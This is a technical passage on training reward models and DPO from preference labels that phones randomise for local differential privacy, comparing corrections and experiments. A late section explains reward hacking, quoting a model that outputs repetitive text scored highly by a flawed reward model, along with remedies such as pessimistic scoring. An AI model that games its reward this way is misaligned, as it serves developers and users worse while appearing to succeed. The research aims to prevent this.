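The first term comes from disagreement among users and the second from the flips. At ε = 1, the second term is 0.92 regardless of how many users prefer A. The first is 0.21 if 70% prefer A but only 0.05 if 95% do, so the flips increase the sum by a larger factor when users mostly agree. Dividing the sum by p(1 − p) gives exactly the multipliers in the table. Warner's simple estimate therefore uses all the information that is left about a single pair.

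With 1,000 clean labels, the standard error of the estimated share is 1.6 percentage points for an evenly split pair, 0.7 points when the true share is 95% and 0.3 points when it is 99%. With 1,000 privatised labels at ε = 1, the standard errors are 3.4, 3.1 and 3.1 points. Duchi and Ruan (2018), in *The Right Complexity Measure in Locally Private Estimation*, prove a general version of this result for shares and for logistic regression with one weight. Some of these problems are easy with clean data, but all are about equally hard under local privacy. According to the paper's subtitle, the right measure "is not the Fisher Information", meaning the information in the true data. Barnes and colleagues reply that the Fisher information in the privatised data works well, which is the quantity used here.

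Reward accuracy should suffer less than the table suggests, because the direction of a clear-cut preference is still easy to find. At ε = 1, about 20 reports are enough to put the estimate two standard errors above 50% when 95% of users prefer A, compared with about 110 when 70% do. On a clear-cut pair, the developer mostly loses the size of the gap, since it becomes hard to tell a 95% preference from a 99% one. That loss matters more for training the language model, which uses the size of the gaps.

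### One strong report or twenty weak ones?

If a user has made 20 comparisons and wants a total privacy budget of ε = 1, her phone could randomise all 20 labels at ε = 0.05 each, or report just one of them, randomised at ε = 1.

| What the phone sends | Labels flipped per 100 | Worth in clean labels (p = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 label at ε = 1 | 27 | 0.19 |
| 5 labels at ε = 0.2 | 45 | 0.04 |
| 20 labels at ε = 0.05 | 49 | 0.01 |

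The single report contains about 18 times as much information as all 20 weak ones. When the budget is small, the information in a label is roughly proportional to the square of its budget. Splitting the budget among 20 labels therefore leaves each with roughly 1/400 of the information that one label would have with the whole budget, and having 20 of them doesn't make up for the loss. The phone should choose the comparison at random, without using the answers, because a choice that depended on her preferences would reveal something about them. The developer gets one pair from her instead of 20, but other users' phones will pick other pairs.

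When the total budget is large enough, it becomes better to split it across several comparisons, because a single label can't be worth more than one clean label, however large its ε. For p = 0.7, a second comparison becomes worthwhile at a total of a little over 3. With a total of 8, the best choice is three labels at about 2.7 each, which together are worth 2.2 clean labels.

All this assumes user-level privacy, which protects all of a user's labels together. *Optimal Differentially Private Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Cai, Chakraborty and Wang, 2025) calls this individual differential privacy. If the privacy budget applied to each comparison separately, the user could send all 20 labels at ε = 1 and supply 20 times as much information as one label would, but the developer could combine them to work out her general opinion.

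Users may also choose different budgets. Xu and colleagues show that the information in a label is then proportional to (2s − 1)², where s is the value for the phone that sent it. One label from a user who chooses ε = 2 carries about as much information as ten from users who choose ε = 0.5, so the labels need to be weighted accordingly. If 500 users choose ε = 2, another 500 choose ε = 0.1, and they are evenly split between A and B, a plain average of all 1,000 corrected labels has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Dropping the second group reduces it to 3, and including that group with the right weights reduces it very slightly further. The noise-aware likelihood applies suitable weights automatically.

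### Estimating many weights at once

A reward model has to learn from thousands of different pairs, and its errors on them are connected. For the linear model with d features, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a squared error below the order of

d/n + d/((e^ε − 1)²n).

The error here is essentially the squared error in the reward gap, averaged over the comparisons in the dataset. The first term is the usual error from estimating d weights from n labels, and the second is the error added by local privacy.

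The proof reduces estimation to identifying which weight vector from a list produced the labels. The list has at least e^(d/32) candidates, any two of which are between h/2 and h apart, so an estimator with error much smaller than h could identify the right one. Because the list is so long, this requires information from the labels that grows in proportion to d. But the KL divergence between the label distributions of any two candidates is at most nh², and private randomisation reduces this limit to (e^ε − 1)²nh² when ε is small. If h² is much below d/((e^ε − 1)²n), no estimator can reliably tell the candidates apart, so a squared error of about that size is unavoidable.

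The bound leaves out constants, so it shows how the error scales but not how many comparisons are needed. At ε = 1, the Fisher calculation shows that even an evenly split pair needs 4.7 times as many labels, whereas the bound, read literally, would require only a third more.

On the other side, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that their debiased estimator has an error of at most about

(constant/γ) × (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) × √(d/n).

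Squaring the middle factor gives 4.7 at ε = 1, the same figure as for an evenly split pair. The two bounds agree on how the error depends on d, n and, for small ε, the privacy budget. They differ by the factor 1/γ, where γ is the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take for any allowed pair. Chowdhury and colleagues put this gap at about e^(LB), but by their own formula 1/γ is

2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB),

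which grows like e^(2LB). If reward gaps can reach 4, it is about 57. Since the error falls with the square root of n, the two bounds could then disagree by a factor of more than 3,000 on the number of comparisons needed.

Most of that disagreement comes from the proofs. The upper bound treats every comparison as if it were as lopsided as the assumptions allow, and the lower bound uses weights so close to zero that every pair is almost evenly split. Real data lie in between, so a developer with a rough reward model can get a better estimate by applying the formula for surviving information to each comparison and summing the results. Chowdhury and colleagues also suggest that a finer analysis of the logistic loss might reduce the exponential factor.

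They checked the pattern with simulated data, using between 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons, privacy budgets (ε) of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and 100 repeats for each sample size. They drew the true weights and the features at random and did not tune the training. The error fell as the number of comparisons grew, and the local estimator always did worse than both the non-private one and one that requires trusting the developer with the labels. The smallest budget is nearly useless at this scale, because 10,000 labels at ε = 0.1 contain no more information than 25 clean ones, and the simulation shown in the paper had five weights to estimate.

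Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2026), in *Convex Optimization with Local Label Differential Privacy*, settle a related question about prediction. They study how far the average loss on new data exceeds the best possible, for any convex loss, which includes the logistic loss of a linear reward model. In the worst case, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of the order of

K·e^ε/(e^ε − 1)²,

or stays the same if this is below 1. K is the number of possible labels, so K = 2 for preferences between two answers. Apart from K, this is the flip noise from the variance formula above. Their lower bound allows the developer to question users repeatedly and adapt each question to earlier replies, as long as the whole exchange stays within the privacy budget. Interactive collection therefore can't avoid the cost.

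They find an improvement when users choose a favourite from many answers. With ordinary randomised response and a small ε, the number of labels needed grows with K², where K is the number of answers. In the new method, the phone sends a random set of answers, which includes the true favourite with probability 1/2 and each other answer with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). The number of labels needed then grows only with K. The new method helps little when there are only two answers.

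### How much of the cost comes from distrust?

If users trusted the developer with their true labels, the proportion of extra labels needed to offset the privacy noise would fall quickly as the dataset grew. Cai and colleagues mention a survey in which 98 students compared statements about immigrants. If all 98 had answered the same question and 70% had preferred A, the sampling error alone would be 4.6 percentage points. A trusted curator who published the share with the standard amount of noise for ε = 1 would add an error of 1.4 points, which about 10% more students would offset. If the students' phones randomly flipped some answers instead, matching the accuracy of the survey without noise would take 5.4 times as many students. With 10,000 students, the curator would need only 0.1% more people, but flipping answers on the phones would still require 5.4 times as many.

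For the linear reward model, Chowdhury and colleagues get a similar result by adding a single noise vector, multiplied by θ, to the total training loss. The privacy part of the error then shrinks like 1/(εn). In the local model it shrinks like 1/(ε√n) for small ε, which is the same rate as the sampling error, so it never becomes negligible by comparison. The gap between their upper and lower bounds is wider by a factor of d in the central model than in the local one. Cai and colleagues prove matching bounds for a simpler problem, in which each item on a fixed list has its own score. There, the privacy part of the error is also inversely proportional to the number of comparisons per item, apart from logarithms, while the sampling part is inversely proportional to the square root of that number.

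### Reward models that aren't linear

Everything so far has counted weights in a linear model, and a full reward model is a neural network. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, drop the linear assumption by replacing the logistic loss with a squared one. They code a report of A as +1 and a report of B as −1, and multiply it by

c = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1),

which is 2.16 at ε = 1. The average of these stretched reports equals the average of the true choices on the same scale, so the model can learn the preference rates by ordinary least squares. For a set H of candidate models, they prove that the average squared error in the predicted preference is at most of the order of

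c² · log|H| ÷ n,

where |H| is the number of candidates. The logarithm takes over the role of d, and c² is again the multiplier for an evenly split pair. They use the method to train a language model directly, with a variant of DPO.

*Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* obtains the same factor c² with the noise-aware likelihood, including when the developer collects comparisons in rounds and chooses later ones based on earlier reports. Wu and colleagues also use that likelihood with a general set of reward models, and describe n privatised labels as an effective sample of (2s − 1)²n. This is the same discount, n/c², since 2s − 1 = 1/c. The formula is accurate for evenly split pairs but overstates the effective sample for clear-cut ones.

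Zhou and colleagues also prove a central-model bound for general models, with c² replaced by a factor of the order of 1 + 1/ε. This factor is much smaller than c² when ε is small, but the error added by privacy no longer vanishes relative to the sampling error as it did in the linear case. Their algorithm has a harder task, because it protects the prompts and answers as well as the labels. It also has to draw a model at random from the whole set of candidates, which they say is computationally inefficient.

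All three papers assume that the set of candidates contains the truth, or a model that corresponds to it. Their main results also assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, although Zhou and colleagues have a version for cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A), with the same factor c. Rewards must have a known limit, and the constants grow exponentially with it. In *Square χPO* and *Improved Bounds*, the factor is e^(2R) for rewards between 0 and R, which is about 3,000 for R = 4. The guarantees for the trained language model also require the comparisons to cover the kind of answers that a good model would write.

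The size of the candidate set is a more basic problem. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that log|H| is about 11 billion, and the guarantee gives no useful bound unless the developer has more comparisons than that. Developers train useful reward models on far fewer, so the theorems are a poor guide to the total number of labels a neural network needs. The multiplier is more useful because it compares privatised labels with clean ones for the same model. If a developer knows from experience that 50,000 clean comparisons are enough, they would need at least 234,000 privatised ones at ε = 1, and more if many of the pairs are clear-cut.

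## What have experiments on language models found?

At ε = 1, 161,000 privatised comparisons should be about as informative as 30,000 clean ones. Training with a corrected loss should therefore produce a language model fairly close to one trained on the true labels, as it did in Jiang and colleagues' tests of PrivDPO.

Other researchers have trained language models on randomised preferences without correcting the loss. *PROPS* (Teku, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses the flip rate to decide which labels to train on. *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* changes the randomiser instead, and *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* applies ordinary randomised response to survey answers.

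| Study | Model size (parameters) | Who adds the noise | Use of the flip rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 2.8–32 billion | A trusted trainer | Corrects the loss |
| Teku and colleagues | 0.4–1 billion | The user's device, in principle | Chooses between labels |
| *Rank-Aware Release* | 0.5 and 7 billion | The user's device | None |
| *Survey Derived Data* | 8 and 9 billion | Whoever holds the survey | None described |

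All four simulated the noise on existing datasets, so no real user's phone flipped any of these labels.

### How much PrivDPO recovers

Jiang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on 161,000 pairs of chat answers (Anthropic-HH), 92,000 pairs of summaries (TL;DR) and 64,000 pairs of answers to general requests (UltraFeedback). Each run made a single pass over the data and was equivalent to using the debiased loss on labels that users' phones had flipped, so the results also apply to a developer who never sees the true labels.

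These runs use DPO's implicit rewards instead of a separate reward model. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B on Anthropic-HH, measured against the true labels of held-out pairs. "Naive" means applying randomised response to the labels and then training with the ordinary DPO loss.

| Training method | Accuracy, ε = 0.5 | Accuracy, ε = 1 | Margin, ε = 0.5 | Margin, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
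| Naive | 58.6% | 60.3% | 0.040 | 0.109 |
| Corrected (PrivDPO) | 59.4% | 63.6% | 0.154 | 0.316 |
| No privacy | 64.8% | 64.8% | 0.393 | 0.393 |

At ε = 1, correction nearly triples the reward margin and raises reward accuracy by 3.3 points. The other models and datasets show a similar pattern. Averaged over all nine combinations of model and dataset at ε = 1, naive training reaches 31% of the margin that DPO reaches without privacy, and corrected training reaches 76%. Their accuracies are 2.6 and 1.2 points below that of non-private DPO. At ε = 0.5, naive and corrected training reach 14% and 57% of the non-private margin, and their accuracies are 5.6 and 3.6 points lower than without privacy.

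So naive training loses most of the scale of the rewards but only a little of the ranking, and correction mainly restores the scale, as the theory of the flips predicts. At ε = 1, bias alone should shrink a reward gap of up to 2 to 37–46% of its size. The corrected runs don't have this bias, but they still lack 24% of the margin, which is a rough measure of the lost information. Together, the two effects should leave naive training with 28–35% of the margin, and it kept 31%. The same calculation for ε = 0.5 gives 11–14%, and the observed figure was 14%. The calculation is too crude to expect such close agreement, but the results suggest that bias and lost information explain most of what naive training loses.

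### Less bias but more noise

For two of their baselines, Jiang and colleagues randomised the coefficient of the DPO gradient with Duchi's mechanism and the Piecewise mechanism, which are standard ways to randomise a number that can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Both give an unbiased gradient, meaning it is right on average, but they add more noise than the privacy guarantee requires because the coefficient can take only two values for a given pair.

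At ε = 1, the Piecewise version had a larger margin and a lower accuracy than naive training in all nine combinations. Duchi's version had a larger margin in all nine and a lower accuracy in seven. On Qwen2.5-3B with Anthropic-HH, for example, it had a margin of 0.138 and an accuracy of 59.5%, compared with 0.109 and 60.3% for naive training.

Jiang and colleagues write that these methods substantially outperform naive training, but at ε = 1 they do so only as measured by the margins. A developer who cares only about ranking answers could do worse with an unbiased method than with a biased one if the unbiased method is noisier. PrivDPO avoids this trade-off because it adds no more noise than randomised response does.

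### Could something else explain the difference?

Most results come from one random seed. Jiang and colleagues report that in preliminary runs, accuracy varied by around 1% between seeds and margins by less than 5%. The 0.8-point gain in accuracy on Qwen2.5-3B at ε = 0.5 could therefore be due to chance. But corrected training had the higher accuracy in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and ε, so its overall advantage is almost certainly not due to chance.

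At the start of DPO every reward gap is zero, so each corrected gradient is exactly 2.16 times the naive one at ε = 1 and 4.08 times at ε = 0.5. With plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate, the corrected run would take larger steps, which alone could give it larger margins after one short epoch.

Jiang and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, cancelling most of any constant factor in them. The results for Duchi's mechanism also count against this explanation. Its gradients start out twice as large as PrivDPO's, but its margins were smaller in all 18 combinations. Its extra noise makes the comparison less clean, however.

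Jiang and colleagues kept the learning rate and β at the values from the original DPO paper, so their results show the benefit of correction over an untuned naive run. A better test would tune both settings separately for each method. A smaller β would let the naive model move further from its starting point, which might recover part of the lost scale and narrow the gap with the corrected model.

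The comparison with non-private DPO is also flawed, because the non-private runs began with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers, while the private runs began with fine-tuning on both answers equally. This difference may account for part of the remaining shortfall. Training non-private DPO on a random 30,000 of the Anthropic-HH comparisons, after the same fine-tuning as the private runs, would show how much of the shortfall is due to lost information.

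Jiang and colleagues say they can't rule out that some of the starting models had already seen these public datasets. This would affect all the methods alike, but it could make the absolute accuracies higher than a developer would get with new preferences.

### Written answers, larger models and leaks

GPT-4.1 compared the written answers of models trained at ε = 0.5. It preferred the corrected model's answer to the naive model's in 56–79% of comparisons, depending on the model and dataset, averaging 65%. Against non-private DPO, the corrected model won 40–50% of comparisons, averaging 47%.

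On Anthropic-HH, versions of Qwen2.5-3B trained with and without the noise correction differed by only 0.8 points in reward accuracy, but GPT-4.1 preferred the corrected version's answers 70% of the time. The likely reason is the size of the reward margin, since a DPO model with a margin of 0.040 has changed very little from its starting point.

Jiang and colleagues also trained larger Qwen2.5 models on Anthropic-HH at ε = 0.5.

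| Parameters | Naive accuracy | Corrected accuracy | Naive margin | Corrected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 58.6% | 59.4% | 0.040 | 0.154 |
| 7 billion | 58.9% | 63.2% | 0.085 | 0.383 |
| 14 billion | 59.1% | 65.6% | 0.081 | 0.388 |
| 32 billion | 55.5% | 65.2% | 0.056 | 0.358 |

For the larger models, correction also improves the ranking substantially, by 9.7 points at 32 billion parameters, so its benefit doesn't disappear as models grow. This doesn't fit the simple account that bias affects only the scale. Naive training can rank answers wrongly if it has to trade one strong preference against several weak ones, but it's not obvious why this should affect a larger model more. A learning rate that suits one size may also be wrong for another. With one run per size and no non-private results for the larger models, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

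In the attack test, correction showed no sign of exposing more about the training labels, even though the model learns more from them. At ε = 1, the attacker's advantage from memorised labels was between 0.6 and 1.0 percentage points for PrivDPO and between 0.7 and 1.2 for naive training, depending on the dataset. Both methods have the same formal guarantee, so a large difference would have been surprising.

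### PROPS: letting the model choose the labels

A partly trained model has its own opinion about which answer people prefer. Teku and colleagues try to use this opinion to repair the flipped labels. Their method, PROPS, works as follows:

1. Randomised response flips the labels, and the developer splits the dataset into two halves.
2. The developer trains a model with DPO on the flipped labels of the first half.
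3. This model predicts the preferred answer for each pair in the second half.
4. For each of these pairs, the developer combines the model's prediction with the flipped label by maximum likelihood, and continues DPO on the combined labels.

The combination requires the error rate of each source. The developer knows how often phones flip labels, and can work out the model's error rate from how often it disagrees with the reports:

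model's error rate = (disagreement rate − flip rate) ÷ (1 − 2 × flip rate).

Warner's survey formula also gives the model's error rate without true labels. At ε = 1, if the model disagrees with 46% of the reports, its error rate is (0.46 − 0.27) ÷ (1 − 2 × 0.27), or 41%.

If the two sources agree, the maximum-likelihood rule uses their common answer, and if they disagree, it follows the source with the lower error rate. The combined label is therefore always the label from the more reliable source, as Teku and colleagues show in their appendix. They also measured the model's real error rate against the true labels, so we can see which source the rule would follow.

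| Privacy budget ε | Labels that phones flip | Model's error rate | Source of the second-stage label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 41% | Model |
| 0.5 | 38% | 40% | Phone |
| 1 | 27% | 37% | Phone |
| 2 | 12% | 36% | Phone |
| 5 | 0.7% | 27% | Phone |

With these error rates, the second stage is the same as naive training on the second half of the data when ε is 0.5 or more. When ε is 0.1, the developer ignores the reports in the second half and trains the model on its own predictions.

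The model also probably learned little from the randomised labels from the phones at ε = 0.1. The largest first stage in these experiments had 1,000 labels, which at this privacy budget contain about as much information as 2.5 clean ones. The model's 59% accuracy must therefore come almost entirely from its earlier training.

Teku and colleagues compared PROPS with naive training on three small models, using GPT-4 as the judge and about 100 test prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that PROPS won or tied.

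| ε | AlpacaEval: Pythia-1B | AlpacaEval: GPT2-Large | AlpacaEval: GPT2-Medium | Truthy-DPO: Pythia-1B | Truthy-DPO: GPT2-Large | Truthy-DPO: GPT2-Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52 | 47 | 55 | 66 | 62 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 76 | 86 | 56 | 71 | 61 |
| 1 | 59 | 71 | 84 | 63 | 52 | 46 |
| 2 | 51 | 38 | 75 | 62 | 58 | 55 |

Counting ties as wins makes PROPS look better than it is. If 10% of comparisons are ties, a figure of 52% means PROPS won 42% and lost 48%.

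A difference in training other than label repair probably produced these gaps. For instance, PROPS trains in two rounds, and some of its runs used a different learning rate from the naive runs. The pattern doesn't fit the explanation that the model repairs the labels. The highest figures, 86% and 84%, are at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, where the measured error rates imply that PROPS uses the phones' labels unchanged. At ε = 2, a model would have to be wrong less than 12% of the time for the rule to use its labels, yet the results range from 38% to 75%.

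More stages didn't clearly help either. With GPT2-Large on Truthy-DPO, two stages beat three 53% to 38% at ε = 0.5 and 57% to 33% at ε = 1, but lost 38% to 44% at ε = 2. The remaining comparisons at each ε were ties.

Teku and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in the final weights. The bound is tighter when the model's error rate is below the flip rate. The proof assumes that the model's mistakes are random flips, but a model tends to repeat its mistakes on similar pairs, and training on its own predictions reinforces them. The proof also uses a result for robust DPO, which corrects its loss for the remaining errors, whereas PROPS trains with the ordinary DPO loss.

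The second stage works with an untrusted developer, because it needs only the prompts, the answers, the flipped labels and the flip rate. Jiang and colleagues criticise the fine-tuning before the first stage, which used 15% of the dataset for Truthy-DPO, as not private. Fine-tuning on both answers equally would fix this, though the model might then lose some of its skill at predicting preferences.

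The noise-aware likelihood makes better use of the same two sources than PROPS does, because it weighs them separately for each pair. PROPS applies one average error rate to every pair and throws away the less reliable source. Jiang and colleagues didn't include PROPS among their baselines, so there is no direct comparison of the two methods.

### Putting the noise on the close calls

When a user ranks eight answers instead of comparing two, marking the best answer as bad does more harm than confusing the fourth-best with the fifth-best. *Rank-Aware Release* uses such differences in harm to design a randomiser for ranked lists.

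The user ranks the answers on the device, which then reports four of them as good and the other four as bad. Each answer has a weight of 4.5 minus its rank, so the best has a weight of 3.5 and the worst −3.5. The device chooses a group of four with a probability proportional to

e^(ε × total weight ÷ 4).

The true top four are the most likely choice. A group that swaps the fourth-best answer for the fifth-best is nearly as likely, and one that swaps the best for the worst is much less so. The baseline marks the true top four as good and then applies randomised response to all eight marks, each with a budget of ε/2. From the mechanism's formula, the chance of a wrong mark at ε = 1 is:

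| True rank of the answer | Rank-aware release | Randomised response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 8 | 27% | 38% |
| 2 or 7 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 or 6 | 39% | 38% |
| 4 or 5 | 46% | 38% |

The average chance of an error is almost the same, 36% against 38%. The improvement comes from moving the errors to answers where the choice was close.

The privacy budget ε covers less for a ranking than for a single comparison, because it applies only to a change in the position of one answer. At ε = 1, such a change can alter the probability of a report by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7, but reversing the whole ranking can alter it by a factor of e^4, or about 55. A user who wants to hide her general opinion therefore gets much less protection than "ε = 1" suggests. The baseline has the same limitation, so comparing against it is fair.

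The experiments used about 60,000 lists, ranked by a reward model instead of people. The developer trained with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from answers marked good or bad and needs no pairs. The developer treated the reported marks as true. The table gives the average win rate on four tests against the same model before preference training.

| Model and method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | No privacy |
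|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B, randomised response | 48.0% | 51.1% | 57.1% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2-0.5B, rank-aware | 51.2% | 52.9% | 59.6% | 60.8% |
| Mistral-7B, randomised response | 84.0% | 84.7% | 85.8% | 87.1% |
| Mistral-7B, rank-aware | 85.2% | 85.3% | 86.7% | 87.1% |

The rank-aware method's gains are modest but consistent. With Mistral-7B at ε = 1, it had the higher average for all three training seeds, by 0.8 points overall. With Qwen2-0.5B at ε = 1, a version that used only which answers were in the top four scored 50.9%, 2 points below the full method. This suggests that the gains come from the detailed ranking on the device.

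Mistral-7B lost only about 3 points at ε = 0.5, even with uncorrected randomised response. Each list supplies eight marks, giving the developer nearly half a million, and the model was already much better than Qwen2-0.5B at using preferences. Win rates near 90% also make differences hard to see. One of the four tests used the same reward model that had supplied the rankings, which may inflate every method's results.

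A developer could also form DPO pairs by taking one answer from each reported group. With Qwen2-0.5B, this gave average win rates of 52.3% at ε = 1 and 56.1% at ε = 3, slightly below KTO's. Neither approach corrects for the known probabilities of error, so better-placed noise has not yet been tested together with a corrected loss.

### Survey answers and repeated labels

*Survey Derived Data* trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B to predict the typical answer to World Values Survey questions. At most privacy budgets (ε), randomised response had lower prediction error than methods that add noise while computing the typical answer or during training. Its error fell quickly as ε rose towards 10 and then matched the non-private result.

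The result is weak evidence about strong privacy, because at ε = 9 the method would be expected to flip fewer than one of the 1,500 training labels. The dataset also contains 20 rewordings of each question with the same typical answer, and the paper describes flipping the label of each record separately. Anyone who saw the privatised labels could then guess the true answer by taking the most common of the 20 labels, which at ε = 1 and with four possible answers would be right about nine times in ten. The privacy budget for each question would be 20ε, not ε. Randomising once and copying the result to all 20 rewordings would avoid this, but would probably make the predictions much worse.

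### Which corrections have researchers tested on reward models?

PrivDPO's results are for DPO. The best evidence for separate reward models comes from Wang and colleagues' work on mistaken labels, where the noise-aware loss usually did better than the debiased one. Jiang and colleagues didn't try the noise-aware loss, so it might improve on their results.

In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) also train separate reward models with a corrected loss. Their labels are judgements of single answers, such as likes, and they use a small set of clean labels to estimate a different error rate for each judgement. If every error rate equals the published flip rate, their loss becomes the debiased loss divided by 2s − 1. They report that their method produces better reward models than other ways of handling noisy labels. Under randomised response, the developer already knows the error rate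 and doesn't have to estimate it, which is the hardest part of their problem.

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) trains a separate reward model under differential privacy but relies on a trusted trainer.

There is much less evidence for Bayesian correction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* tests a Bayesian reward model after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a fixed share of pairs. The paper uses the swaps to represent human error and disagreement, and doesn't test whether the posterior has the right width at a published flip rate.

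| Claim about Bayesian correction | Tested on language models? |
|---|---|
| The noise-aware loss, which finds the peak of the posterior under a flat prior, beats naive training on flipped labels | Yes, by Wang and colleagues |
| A posterior over the last layer can help a developer choose which answers to compare | Yes, by Cercola and colleagues, but without privacy noise |
| A 95% interval contains the true reward gap 95% of the time when phones flip the labels | Apparently not |
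| Averaging over the posterior predicts choices better than a single corrected estimate when labels are few | Apparently not |
| A Laplace approximation is good enough despite the risk of several peaks | Apparently not |

The untested claims are the ones that would justify the extra work of computing a posterior.

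## Does the recovered reward model still guide a language model well?

A reward model can rank ordinary answers well and still guide a language model badly. Reward accuracy is measured on a fixed set of comparisons, whose answers were not chosen for their scores. Training pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, including some that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. Flipped labels make the reward model's errors larger, even after correction, and training the language model can amplify these errors.

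### The highest score is often a mistake

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the app shows the one with the highest score.

Suppose the true rewards of the answers to a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent random error with standard deviation 0.5. If that error comes entirely from having too few labels, randomising the labels at ε = 1 makes the error's variance about five times as large, which raises its standard deviation to 1.12.

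| | Clean labels | Privatised labels, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 85% | 73% |
| Score of the best of 16 answers | 1.97 | 2.65 |
| True reward of that answer | 1.58 | 1.18 |
| Overestimate | 0.39 | 1.47 |

The noisier reward model picks a worse answer and gives it a higher score, so a developer who looked only at the scores would think that privacy had helped.

In this example, a larger n still improves the true reward, because the errors are equally large for all answers. Real reward models make their worst errors on answers unlike anything in the training data. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is junk that the reward model scores above everything else. A junk answer is then chosen 1.6% of the time with 16 answers per prompt, and 63% of the time with 1,000, so the score keeps rising while the true reward falls. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking. *Bayesian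 Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from reinforcement learning. A model asked to name a company that gives back to the community repeated phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The reward model used for training scored this answer at 7.1, while a larger one that stood in for human judgement scored it at −0.9.

A reward model's accuracy is a weak guide to the quality of the language model trained with it. In synthetic experiments, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two, and reward models with similar accuracy produced language models of quite different quality. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that the best language models came from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones.

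### A wrong scale changes the KL penalty

Best-of-n selection uses only the ranking, but under a KL penalty with weight β, the size of the reward gaps matters too. The best language model depends on r/β, so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β. At ε = 1, naive training shrinks small gaps to 46% of their size, so β = 1 acts on them like β = 2.16.

In this example, two prompts each have two possible answers, and the starting model writes the better answer 20% of the time for each prompt. The true reward gap between the answers is 1 for the first prompt and 4 for the second. Naive training at ε = 1 shrinks these gaps to 0.43 and 0.96. The table shows how often the trained language model writes the better answer.

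| Reward model and penalty | True gap of 1 | True gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards, β = 1 | 40% | 93% |
| Naive rewards, β = 1 | 28% | 39% |
| Naive rewards, β = 0.43 | 40% | 69% |
| Naive rewards, β = 0.24 | 60% | 93% |

With naive rewards and the original penalty, the language model still writes the worse answer most of the time, even where 98% of people would prefer the other one. Lowering the penalty weight β to 0.43 corrects this on the first prompt but not the second. Lowering it to 0.24 corrects the second, but the model then gives the better answer too often on the first, where only 73% of people prefer it. A small β also lets the model optimise the reward more aggressively, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, including where the reward model is wrong.

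Shrunken rewards can also slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the language model is likely to write. In the paper's theorem, the minimum training time is proportional to the variance of those scores raised to the power −1/3. Multiplying all rewards by 0.46 cuts the variance to 21% of its original value, which raises this minimum by about two thirds. Developers commonly rescale rewards to a standard spread, which would undo even shrinkage but not the uneven shrinkage that naive training causes.

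GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of answers, so one mistaken score can distort the rewards for the others. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of four answers to a request for a brief tip. The reward model gives a good answer 8 and a padded, repetitive one 20. The group's average is 9, so after rescaling the good answer gets −0.15 and the padded one +1.66, and training then discourages the good answer.

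### Scoring answers by a lower bound

The usual remedy is pessimism, which means scoring an answer by a lower confidence bound on its reward instead of the best estimate. If the training data contain little evidence about an answer, the bound is far below the estimate, so the answer is less likely to be chosen by mistake.

The developer needs to decide how far to lower the score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, imagine an adversary who may alter the posterior to make the reward worse, but pays a price for moving it. If the posterior for an answer's reward is normal, the worst case is

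mean − variance ÷ (2β).

For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the KL penalty's β for the adversary's price as well, and note that the two could differ.

Suppose β = 0.5, a familiar answer has a posterior mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and a strange answer has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The strange answer ranks higher on the plain estimate, but the familiar answer ranks higher on the pessimistic score, at 1.96 against 1.50.

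In the Bayesian version of the same calculation, which has no adversary, the variance term is added instead of subtracted, so Bayes' rule alone doesn't justify pessimism. The argument for subtracting the term is that searching for high scores tends to find the reward model's errors.

The formula works well only if the variance is accurate, which is why the noise-aware posterior matters. If the developer trained with the debiased loss and treated it as a negative log-likelihood, the variance would be 5.4 times too small at ε = 1 for pairs with a 70% preference. The strange answer's score would then fall by only 0.19 points, and it would win again, by 2.3 to 2.0.

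For weak preferences, a naive posterior shrinks the rewards and their uncertainty by about the same factor, so a smaller β mostly compensates, but for strong preferences it is badly overconfident. If 98% of 1,000 users prefer A, the true gap is 4 and about 723 phones report A at ε = 1. The naive 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.82 to 1.10. The noise-aware interval runs from about 2.4 to more than 6, because a 98% preference and a unanimous one produce nearly the same number of reports for A. A lower bound from the noise-aware posterior still reflects a strong preference without assuming that it is extreme.

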